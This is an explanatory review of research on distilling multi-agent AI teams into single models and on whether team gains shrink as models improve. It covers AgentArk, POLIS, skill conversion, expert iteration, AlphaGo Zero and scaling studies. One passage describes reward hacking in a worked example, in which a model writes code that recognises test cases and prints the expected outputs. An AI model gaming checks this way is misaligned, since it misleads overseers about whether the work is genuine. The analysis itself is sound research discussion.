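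Averaged over four maths and science tests, the models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 points. Zhuang also trained each model alone with six published methods, and POLIS beat the best of these by 2.9 to 6.5 points. For three of the four models, training alone therefore achieved more than half of the gain. The exception, and the most informative case, is Gemma3-4B, the strongest model in the group. It rose from 51.8% to 60.6% even though all its peers were weaker, while the best method for training it alone took it to 55.6%. The remaining gain of about 5 points might come from the group.

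The unanimous check was essential. The four models averaged about 41.5% before training and 54.8% after training with the full system. Without the check, they averaged 37.8% after training, so training on unchecked answers was worse than no training. This agrees with the earlier finding that a team's worth depends heavily on how it chooses among answers, and extends that finding from run time to training data.

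These results favour absorption more than AgentArk's do, but the solitary methods are still an incomplete control. They differ from POLIS in many ways besides the absence of peers, and Zhuang did not match token use. Zhuang's four models also come from different families, so they make different mistakes, an advantage that five copies of one model would lack. Zhuang found that mixed groups improved faster than uniform ones.

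### Students that use tools

AgentArk's students only reason in text. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), working for the phone maker OPPO, trained students that also search the web and run code. They rewrote each recording of a strong multi-agent system at work as one continuous sequence in which a single model switches between roles and tools. The student first learned to reproduce these sequences, then improved further through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The finished model performs all the roles within one context.

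Here too the teacher was the stronger model. The students were trained from Qwen2.5 models with at most 32 billion weights. According to *A²FM* (2025), a later paper from OPPO, the OAgents team ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and scored 13.7% on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts on the web. The Chain-of-Agents student scored 11.1%. A small open model that comes within 3 points of a team running on a large commercial model is a useful product. But the result is hard to interpret as evidence for the five-step argument, because the right comparison would be between the team and a student built on GPT-4.1 itself.

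*A²FM* also describes a way to learn from several teachers without a team. The student model first classifies each question, then answers at once, reasons at length, or uses tools. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, supplied the training examples for long reasoning, and DeepSeek V3.1 supplied those for the other two modes. When it was unclear which mode suited a question, the researchers chose the one that had been most accurate on it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the student for reaching right answers with little computation.

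During this training, the student's loss counts only the tokens the student has to write, such as its plans and search queries, and leaves out the text that tools return. Including that text would train the student to memorise web pages instead of learning when to look something up.

The resulting model, which also has 32 billion weights, learned from single models. It scored 13.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 11.1% for the student that learned from a team. The two projects differ in too many ways, including their dates and the quality of the teachers, to show whether teams are better teachers. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that a student needs a team's transcripts to learn to use tools. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the new student cost about half a US cent per correct answer, 45% less than when it reasoned at length on every question.

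AgentArk reports one experiment in which the teachers were five models from different families, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B. The student models Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-7B gained only about half a point and 1.9 to 2.7 points, respectively, whereas five copies of Qwen3-32B had raised Gemma-7B by 12 points on GSM8K under reinforcement learning. Using different models as teachers therefore did not automatically train students better.

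### Agents turned into skills

A team can also be turned into one agent without changing the model's weights, which takes less compute than training. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), Xiaoxiao Li, who also worked on AgentArk, rewrites each member of a team as a *skill*, which consists of a short description, instructions for carrying it out and, where necessary, a tool. One agent reads the descriptions and chooses which skill to use next.

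Li gives the conditions under which this conversion is exact, meaning that the single agent gives every answer with the same probability as the team. The members' work must fit into a sequence without losing information, and all members must see the same history and run on the same model. An assembly line of agents meets these conditions, as does a writer who revises after a critic's comments, but debates, independent parallel attempts and agents with private information do not meet all of them. AgentArk can still train its student models on debates because it aims only for a score similar to the team's.

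Li tested three convertible teams, all on GPT-4o-mini. The converted agent does the whole job in one call to the model.

| Test | Team | Team's score | Single agent's score | Tokens per task, team | Tokens per task, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Decomposer, solver, verifier | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Coder, critic, refiner | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
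| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Router, retriever, reasoner, aggregator | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single agent roughly matched the team's accuracy with about half the tokens. The HumanEval row proves little, because Li checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it worked. Li also did not report GPT-4o-mini's score without any roles, so we can't tell how large a team gain the skills preserved. For the teams it covers, the experiment does support step 2 of the argument, since one agent with the same instructions could replace the team. It does not show that the next model will work this way without being given the instructions.

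The conversion also becomes less reliable as the number of skills grows. In libraries of 5 to 200 skills, the agent chose the right one reliably up to a certain size, beyond which accuracy dropped sharply. Similar descriptions caused many of the errors, more than the number of skills alone. An agent choosing between "summarise a contract" and "list a contract's main terms" can go wrong even in a small library. Li's first results suggest that sorting skills into categories, so that the agent picks a category and then a skill, restores much of the accuracy. A lead agent choosing among many subagents by their descriptions would presumably face the same difficulty, so this is only partly a disadvantage of working alone.

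Some of a team's procedure is not worth copying either. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) divide what a data-analysis team knows into resources, such as tools and facts, and guidance on the order of steps and which options to consider. They gave one agent the resources and tested it with and without the guidance on the same problems of estimating causal effects from data. The guidance raised the score by 19.6 points on a normalised scale when the score depended on choosing the right statistical method, but lowered it by 10.3 points when the score depended on how close the final number was to the truth.

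Their explanation is that guidance narrows what the agent tries. This helps if different approaches lead to clearly different scores and the team's approach is a good one. It hurts if many approaches do well, because then the agent gives up good alternatives. To predict which case applies, they run an agent several times on a question and calculate

*F* = 1 − *ρ*(*U*, *V*)

where *U* is how much two runs differ in behaviour, *V* is how much they differ in score, and *ρ* is the rank correlation between the two over all pairs of runs. If runs that differ more in behaviour also differ more in score, *F* is close to 0, and the guidance is worth copying. If the two are unrelated, *F* is close to 1. From records of the agent's steps, Xu and colleagues estimated *F* at 0.55 for the choice of method and 0.85 for the numerical error. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of guidance fell as *F* rose,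 with a correlation of −0.80.

Xu and colleagues studied written skills, not model weights, and only on structured data science. If their findings also hold for training, a developer who distils a team's whole routine into the next model could lose part of the team's gain, or even lower the score, on tasks with many good solutions.

### Long tasks

On short problems with a known answer, experiments show that a student can learn a more orderly and self-checking style from a team's transcripts. Its accuracy often rises too, though usually only a little and mostly on familiar material. There is less evidence on tool use. Luo and colleagues left tools and memory to future work, and the students in Chain-of-Agents learned from a much stronger model. None of these experiments trained a student on work that a team did over hours or days.

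The survey of agent distillation uses a software example to show why long work would be harder to copy. A library has removed a function that a program depends on. The teacher agent replaces the function everywhere, and the test for that function passes, but the full set of tests shows that something else has broken. The agent undoes its changes, adds a small adapter in one place and runs all the tests again. The useful lesson is to make local repairs and run every test before moving on, but the transcript mixes that lesson with file names, version numbers and a failed patch. Somebody has to separate the lesson from these details before the transcript is good training data.

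AgentArk avoids most of this work because its problems are short and have answer keys. A trace that ends in the right answer probably consists mostly of sound steps. When a project takes a team two days, it is much harder to tell from a successful result which of several thousand steps are worth copying. The record may also be too long to fit in one model's context during training. A developer could train the student on pieces of the record instead, but the student would then practise the subagents' jobs separately and would need other training to learn how to divide the project and combine the results.

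## Repeating the cycle with reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments above trained a student once, but a developer can repeat the process. If the student is better than the model it started from, a team of its copies should beat the old team, and the new team's work can train an even better student. Researchers call the first half of this cycle *amplification*. The model stays the same but produces better output because it gets more computation, through a long search or many copies. Distillation then trains the model to produce that output directly.

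Three groups arrived at the idea independently in 2017. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration and tried it on the board game Hex. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used it to build the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed it as a general way of training AI systems and discussed the Go program in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). In both games, the amplifier is a search through possible moves instead of a team. The games are still the best place to start because the programs went through many rounds and their strength is easy to measure.

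### Learning from a search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Anthony and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out thousands of simulated games from the current position, gives more simulations to moves that have done well so far, and finally chooses the move it explored most. A neural network then learned to pick a move at once, without looking ahead. For each position *s*, training made this quantity as small as possible:

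loss = −Σₐ ( *n*(*s*, *a*) / *n*(*s*) ) log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *n*(*s*) is the number of simulations the search ran, *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number that tried move *a*, and *π* is the probability the network gives to that move. If 6,000 of 10,000 simulations went to one move, 3,500 to another and 500 to a third, the network should learn to give them 60%, 35% and 5%. A network trained only on the winning move cannot learn that the runner-up was nearly as good. Anthony and colleagues trained networks both ways. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the one trained on the full proportions was 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, so it should win about 57% of games between them.

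After three more batches of 100,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so distillation recovered the whole gain. But in an earlier project on Atari video games, a network trained on 800,000 moves chosen by a search still played much worse than that search.

The next step was to put the network back into the search, where it guided the simulations towards promising moves. The combined system won 97% of its games against the plain search, whereas the plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. In later rounds, the networks alone comfortably beat the complete search systems from earlier in training, which is the pattern the absorption argument predicts for agent teams.

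Anthony and colleagues name two things that set the speed of this process: how far the search is ahead of the network, and how much of that lead the next network recovers. In symbols, the network improves in each round by

*c* × *g*

where *g* is the gap between the network and the search built on it, and *c* is the share of the gap that training closes. For agents, *g* is the team gain and *c* is the absorbed share. In the first round of Hex, *c* was about 1.

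### AlphaGo Zero

The network in AlphaGo Zero takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move in a real game, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by these outputs. During training, it played against itself using this search. The network then learned to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game, and the improved network guided the next round of search. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play (Google DeepMind, 2017).

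Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale. If an opponent's rating is *d* points higher, a player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)). The last column of the table applies this formula to AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search.

| System | Elo rating | Expected score of AlphaGo Zero's network alone against it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015), with search | 3,144 | 37% |
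| AlphaGo Lee (2016), with search | 3,739 | 2% |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), network alone | 3,055 | |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), with search | 5,185 | about 1 game in 200,000 |

Without any search, the network nearly matches the complete large search system that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui two years earlier, in 2015. Yet search still adds 2,130 points to the network that learned from it. So a network can absorb most of what an older system could do and still be much weaker than the full system it belongs to.

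The gap stopped closing after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices. At that point *g* was still 2,130 points, but *c* had fallen to about zero. This is probably because a network of fixed size does the same amount of calculation for every position, while the search works through the consequences of the particular position.

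Using each full system's rating to predict the rating of a future bare network would have given mixed results. AlphaGo Fan's rating was about right for the 2017 network, but AlphaGo Lee's was nearly 700 points too high. Both ratings were far too low as forecasts of the next full system, AlphaGo Lee's by more than 1,400 points.

### The cycle in language models

Christiano's post describes two ways an amplifier could replace the tree search outside Go. It could break a question into pieces and call the model on each, as a lead agent does with subagents today, or it could call the model many times to think longer about one issue, as in a long chain of thought. Training then teaches the model to give the amplifier's result directly. Because a better model also makes a better amplifier, the model "chases this moving target".

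The philosopher Toby Ord describes this cycle for a model such as GPT-4o in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A developer would first amplify the model with a very large number of calls that simulate careful reasoning. A new model would then learn to produce the final answers without the hidden reasoning, and the developer would amplify that model in turn. Ord thinks this might raise capabilities quickly but writes that it is "not at all clear" that it would work. It might plateau early, need ever larger networks, or take years of engineering.

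Reasoning models get there somewhat differently, because reinforcement learning keeps the long chain of thought and makes it more useful. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Training then turns these rewards into advantages within each group of attempts, as in AgentArk's third method. The several attempts and the checker together form the amplified system, and the update moves a single attempt towards that system's result.

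If all the attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the researchers drop it. The remaining problems have conflicting answers, which the researchers use to train the same model to criticise other opinions in a debate. Their method aims to improve the model both alone and in a team.

A small experiment shows how this kind of training can bring a team's habits into one model's output. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-weight model, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the right answer and the rest on correct formatting. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 training steps.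 At step 40, the model went through combinations mechanically. By step 120, it was writing "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". It also checked its results against the target more often and went back when an approach failed. None of these habits earned a reward directly, so they presumably spread because they led to right answers.

### Several voices in one model

Kim and colleagues argue that this happens in large reasoning models too, producing what they call a "society of thought", a chain of thought that reads like a conversation among people with different views. To test this, they gave six models 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and other fields, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count signs of dialogue in the outputs. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model without the reasoning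 training.

On the same problems, and after correcting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions and 21 points more likely to switch to a different viewpoint. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a chemistry problem, the judge model identified five perspectives, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem from a single perspective, without correcting itself, and got it wrong.

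To test whether the dialogue helps produce right answers, the researchers changed a model's internal activity while it worked. They used a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate patterns. One of these patterns is active on words such as "Oh!" in conversations. Strengthening it raised accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also led to about six more checks per problem, which may explain part of the gain. But in the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and the other strategies they counted explained only a small part of the effect.

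Their most relevant experiment for absorption partly supplies the control that AgentArk lacked. Before reinforcement learning, one copy of Qwen-2.5-3B studied solutions written as dialogues among several characters, and another studied solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the first copy reached about 38% accuracy and the second 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B the gap was larger, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. A student can therefore benefit from a team's style of writing as well as from its correct solutions. But a single larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, wrote the dialogues, so the students benefited from the form of a debate without an actual team. A copy of Qwen-2.5-3B that studied neither kind of text also caught up eventually, and developed the conversational habits on its own.

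These experiments used small models on simple tasks, and the presence of voices is harder to establish than the accuracy figures. The researchers checked their judge on transcripts of human debates, where it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. A model's chain of thought has no actual speakers to check the judge against. Whether a passage contains two voices or one person changing their mind depends partly on how one describes it. *DialogueReason* (2025), for example, attributes the word "Wait" in an ordinary chain of thought to a "reflection agent". Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model simulates a group or a single mind imagining one. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes the wider, unsettled dispute about what such models are doing.

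The absorption argument depends less on whether the voices are real than on whether they can replace separate agents. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared private reflection with debate on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of advanced knowledge. Five agents answered each question, and when they disagreed, each either reconsidered its answer alone or read the others' reasoning first. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 76.22% to 77.35% in both cases, but debate used 57% more tokens. On the disputed questions, individual agents were more accurate after debate (45.9%) than after private reflection (42.2%), but this did not improve the vote. A single model that learns to question itself may therefore get most of the benefit of debate on this kind of test.

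People who accept these findings still draw opposite conclusions from them. An advocate of absorption would say that teams become unnecessary once one model can hold the debate internally. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, 2026) uses the same findings to argue that intelligence is social by nature and that progress will depend on designing larger systems of cooperating people and AIs. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the society-of-thought study. The article's forecast resembles what happened with AlphaGo Zero, where a better network led to a much stronger search.

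### Where the cycle breaks

Every game of Go ends with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero always had a clear result to learn from, which most work doesn't provide. In the discussion below Christiano's post, one commenter observed that these results keep the network from drifting away from reality, and that even a game between two bad players produces a useful signal. Someone conceded in reply that the Go program is "better-grounded" than the general scheme. Ord expects the cycle to work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check a solution. For essays, he suggests that a developer could generate many, edit them over several rounds and keep the best, but the result would then depend on the judge's taste.

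*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train a system without a checker by building up from easier problems. The system first learns small tasks. Humans then break slightly larger tasks into pieces it can already solve, and the combined solutions become training data for doing the larger tasks in one go. OpenAI contrasted this with expert iteration, which strengthens an existing training signal rather than creating one. The method needs tasks that divide well, and an early mistake can end up in the training data for later tasks that build on it.

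A checker with a blind spot is more dangerous than one that is merely unreliable, because training rewards the answers that exploit it, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Suppose a model gives a right answer 30% of the time, and in another 5% of its attempts uses a trick that always passes, such as code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. The checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones. After each round of training, the model gives each kind of answer as often as it appeared among the accepted answers in the previous round. After three rounds, 81% of its answers are right. Accuracy then falls, because the trick passes more often than right answers do, and after 17 rounds tricks are as common as right answers. The checker's acceptance rate rises the whole time. An experiment with a single round of training would have shown only the improvement.

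Checking only the final answer can also leave poor reasoning in the training data. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) reports that debates among agents tended to preserve accuracy but made the reasoning less faithful. If that is common, a developer who keeps every debate transcript that ends in a right answer will also train on some arguments that don't support that answer.

The cycle also stops when amplification no longer finds anything better. According to Ord, many ways of using more computation on a task eventually reach a plateau, and raising it takes research. OpenAI had made progress on this by early 2025, when its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as the small reasoning model o1-mini. But if no attempt solves a problem, training has no success to reinforce.

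Repetition can also make a model's attempts more alike. A model that always tries the approach that worked last time gains little from a second attempt, and a team of its copies will disagree less. The game programs needed protection against this. AlphaGo Zero added random noise to its move probabilities at the start of each search, and Anthony and colleagues made their search try every available move at least once. Developers of language models would need an equivalent, such as keeping several different solutions to each problem. Without one, the team gain could shrink because the team explores less well, and someone who compared only the two scores might mistake this for absorption.

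### What laboratories have disclosed

There is good public evidence for the separate parts of the cycle, but little on whether companies have joined them together. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart in which the model's score on a mathematics competition rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. DeepSeek has described the rewards it used to train R1, and Kim and colleagues copied them for their small models. DeepSeek's distilled models, including the one in the steering experiment, are smaller models trained on a large reasoning model's output. They are much weaker than the large model, so they do not show a company using a compute-heavy system to build a better successor.

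The claim that OpenAI trained o3 on many runs of o1 is often repeated but poorly sourced. Ord only suggests that the company "may have" done this, and gives no source. Gwern's comment about training on o1's solutions is also an outsider's inference, although a plausible one. As a possible motive, Ord adds that developers may be running out of good text. He quotes court documents indicating that Meta's Llama 3 team used a pirated library of books because it could not reach the level of GPT-4 without them. One replacement would be proofs and programs that an expensive model has written and a computer has checked, which a company could add to the text it uses to train its next model from scratch.

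Outsiders might not notice if a company did this. Heavy computation makes a product slower and more expensive for customers, but they don't see the computation used inside a training programme. Ord points out that a company could go through several rounds and substantially improve its best model before anyone else knew.

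## Whether the team's advantage shrinks as models improve

Outsiders can still look for signs that developers are training a team's behaviour into single models by running the same team design on an older and a newer model. If developers are doing this, the team should add less to what a single model can do when it runs on the newer one. Several studies have found this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a team's gain can also shrink when nobody has trained a model on a team's work.

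### Three old teams on a newer model

In a May 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues ran three agent teams from the ChatGPT period on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested MetaGPT, which gives its agents jobs in an imaginary software company, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A team of an analyst, a coder and a tester worked on MBPP, and a group of agents debated the maths problems in GSM8K. The ChatGPT scores come from the papers that introduced the teams.

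| Test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Gemini 2.0 Flash team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| MBPP | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

With the newer model, the team's advantage over a single model fell from 20.7 points to 3.0 on HumanEval, from 16.0 to 1.2 on MBPP and from 8 to 0.8 on GSM8K. On every test, the newer model alone also beat the older model's team, by between 2.5 and 11.4 points. The paper gives the 20.7-point gain as 10.7% and the 8-point gain as 9%, apparently by mistake. Its summary that the advantage fell from 10% to 3% seems to repeat the first error and so understates the drop.

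The small gain that remained required many more tokens. On GSM8K, the team read about 35 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote about 13 times as many. It solved about 11 more of the test's 1,319 problems.

Gao and colleagues think a team can do little better than the agent that handles its hardest step, and a stronger model makes that step easier for a single agent too. Teams also add mistakes of their own. In one programming task, the analyst and the tester raised so many unlikely edge cases that the coder failed. In a maths debate, one solver correctly answered 55, but the summariser reported only that the solvers disagreed, and that solver changed its answer to 28 in the next round.

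Another of their results fits less well with a steadily shrinking gap. The team and the single agent either both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of problems. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash increased the number of problems that both solved, but the number that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved each stayed about the same. The team's gain is the difference between those last two numbers, so it cannot have changed much from one model to the next.

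Some of the steep fall in the table may therefore come from the switch between research groups. People who introduce a new team design have little reason to search for the best single-agent prompt to compare it with, and a weak baseline would inflate the ChatGPT gains. Gao and colleagues also kept the original set-ups, which other researchers had designed for ChatGPT. A team designed for Gemini might have gained more.

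### Scores close to the maximum

On its own, Gemini 2.0 Flash solves 93.8% of GSM8K, so a team built on it could gain at most 6.2 percentage points. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of a test called CORE-Bench, notes that top agents on many widely used tests now score close to the maximum, and their scores often differ by so little that chance could explain the gap.

The ceiling affects the team's advantage well before a model reaches it. Take the same team of five agents, which try each task independently and have a perfect checker to choose among their answers, and suppose all tasks are equally hard.

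| One agent's success rate | Team's success rate | Team gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 18 points |
| 15% | 56% | 41 points |
| 33% | 86% | 53 points |
| 60% | 99% | 39 points |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 points |

As the model improves on a fixed test, this team's gain first grows and then shrinks, even though the model's training used nothing from a team. A researcher who measured the gain when the model scored 33% and again when it scored 90% would see the gain fall by four fifths, and might wrongly conclude that the model had absorbed the team's abilities.

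Measuring the share of the single agent's errors that the team removes partly corrects for the ceiling. The ChatGPT team removed 63% of errors on HumanEval, 33% on MBPP and 35% on GSM8K, while the Gemini team removed 31%, 6% and 13%. The ceiling alone does not predict this drop. The idealised team above would remove a growing share of errors as its model improved, because a better model rarely fails five times in a row.

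So teams were less useful to the newer model, even after this correction. One possible reason is that Gemini already does in a single answer some of what the old teams did, as the absorption argument requires. Another is that a team can do little about the errors that remain. A model that solves nine problems in ten probably fails mostly on problems it never solves, and on a few where the test itself is wrong.

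### Memorised answers

A model may also have seen the test questions during training. HumanEval, MBPP and GSM8K had been public for more than three years when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model has memorized an answer, it gets the problem right alone, and a team cannot improve on that.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test. On the other problems, it scores 50% alone and 70% as a team. Over the whole test, it will score 70% alone and 82% as a team. The team's advantage is therefore 20 points on unfamiliar problems but only 12 points on the whole test.

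Memorisation could account for much of the drop in the team's gain on HumanEval and GSM8K, but probably not for the whole drop on MBPP. If the team gain on unfamiliar MBPP problems were still 16 points, Gemini would need to have memorised about 92% of the test for the overall gain to fall to 1.2 points, but it solves only 79.6% of the test without a team.

### General progress

If score ceilings and memorised answers do not fully explain the drop in the team's advantage, the newer model has become better at working without a team, but this does not show that it learned from one. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves a checking agent less to find, whether or not its developer ever ran a team.

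Results on individual problems would not easily settle the matter either. If the absorption view is right, the new single agent should solve the problems that used to need a team. But the old model could almost solve those problems, so any kind of progress would let a new model solve them early. Separating the two explanations would require the controlled training experiment described earlier.

Models may also be improving faster at tasks than at working together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight widely used models in an environment where helping a teammate carried no penalty, and found that the more capable models were not reliably the more cooperative ones. If that holds generally, poor teamwork explains part of the decline in the team's advantage. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* is consistent with this, finding that the best coding agents lose nearly half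 their capability when two share a job. Developers could then increase the team's advantage again by training agents to cooperate, which Epoch AI expects them to do.

### A threshold near 45%

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, first released in December 2025) describes a larger experiment that varied the model, the task and the kind of team separately. The researchers, most of them at Google, are a different group from the one that studied societies of thought. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and the system simply joined their answers together. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked work. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion between agents.

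They ran these five systems with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four tests, and with eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. All systems had the same prompts and tools. The table shows averages over the models, with the tests ordered by the single agent's score.

| Test | Kind of task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
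| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |

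How much a team helps depends heavily on the task. A question about a merger divides well, because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three moves, but one team used three agents for it. One looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and the third did the crafting.

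To find a general rule, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a system's score from properties of the model, the task and the team. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score on that task, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that extra agents lower the score.

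This threshold bears on absorption because it is far below the maximum score. When a single agent fails on half the tasks, a team still has plenty of room to improve, so a lack of room cannot be why the team stops helping. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to coordination overhead. With a fixed budget, the tokens agents use for messages are not available for reasoning, and the messages help less as the single agent gets better. Like the other explanations above, this one does not involve training on a team's work.

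The budgets were less equal than this account suggests. Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens, but they allowed the single agent at most 10 steps, while the three subagents in a centralised team could take up to 45 in total. A centralised team used about three times as many tokens per success. Any imbalance therefore probably favoured the teams, which makes their losses more convincing and their large gain on Finance Agent less so.

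The 45% figure is also much less precise than it sounds. The first number in the expression, 0.040, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. With the other number held fixed, the crossing point could be anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below the average to two thirds above it. The average single-agent score was 46.6%, so a crossing point above the average should be higher than that.

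The statistical support is mixed too. Results on the same test resemble one another, so 260 configurations on six tests carry less information than 260 independent results. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that makes extra agents less useful at high scores was no longer significant (*p* = 0.105). The term for the single agent's score alone remained significant (*p* = 0.004), but it is positive, so it shows that all systems tend to score higher where the single agent does, which is unsurprising. Kim and colleagues present it as confirming that capable agents outgrow teams, but that is a different claim.

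They also checked the threshold on the 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of them (94%). Each score is based on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The equation above was also fitted to data that included these pairings, so they are not a fully independent test.

The threshold also has exceptions. OpenAI's three models averaged 46.5% alone on Finance Agent, just above the threshold, and 79% as a centralised team. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That description is fair, because the equation correctly predicted the best kind of system for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, but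 explained only about 37% of the variation in their scores.

The rule is also weaker evidence about newer models than the journal title implies. The single agent's score probably varies mostly because the tests differ, since a model that does well on office tasks may still do badly at web research. The regression showed no clear sign that a model's general ability changed how much coordination helped or hurt. The data best support the conclusion that teams help less on tasks a single agent already does well. A newer model does more tasks well, so teams will help it on fewer of the old tasks.

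### Models from 2026

In a more recent experiment, one model left a team nothing to repair. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three language models write formal design documents for an underwater robot. The single agent made one attempt at each stage. In the team, one agent wrote a draft, others checked and reorganised it, and a repair agent stepped in if the document failed an automatic check. Each system ran ten times.

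| Model | Design language with valid syntax, alone | With the team | Runs that built a working system model, alone | With the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 50% | 100% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-max | 0% | 80% | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no syntax errors, so the team had none to correct. The team's reorganising agents made the design slightly worse by adding too much, and its agreement with an expert's design fell from 0.92 to 0.86 out of 1. Qwen3-max failed in every run because it left out one compulsory line at the top of the file.

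Correct syntax is the kind of gain from teamwork that a developer could most easily train into a model, because a program can check it instantly. Sonnet's perfect score is consistent with such training, but no more so than with any other way of learning the notation.

The last two columns give reason not to rank these models by strength. Sonnet's code never produced a working system model, with or without the team, while the DeepSeek team succeeded every time. A team may add nothing because the model has no errors left to fix or because the team cannot fix them, and only the first case looks like absorption. The three models also come from different companies and roughly the same period, so the experiment does not compare one generation with the next.

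Evidence about scaffolds in general, rather than teams, is mixed. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 729 tasks in business software made by their employer, ServiceNow, and two other providers. The agent used either a web browser, a catalogue of ready-made tools, or only a command line and a file system. They ran the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

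The command line matched or beat the browser with three of the models and did about a point worse with Opus 4.6. It always cost less. This agrees with Brown's view that capable models need little around them. The ready-made tools had success rates of 33–39%, compared with 73–79% for the command line, in large part because they did not cover what the tasks required. Replacing them with a single general tool for sending requests to the software closed nearly the whole gap.

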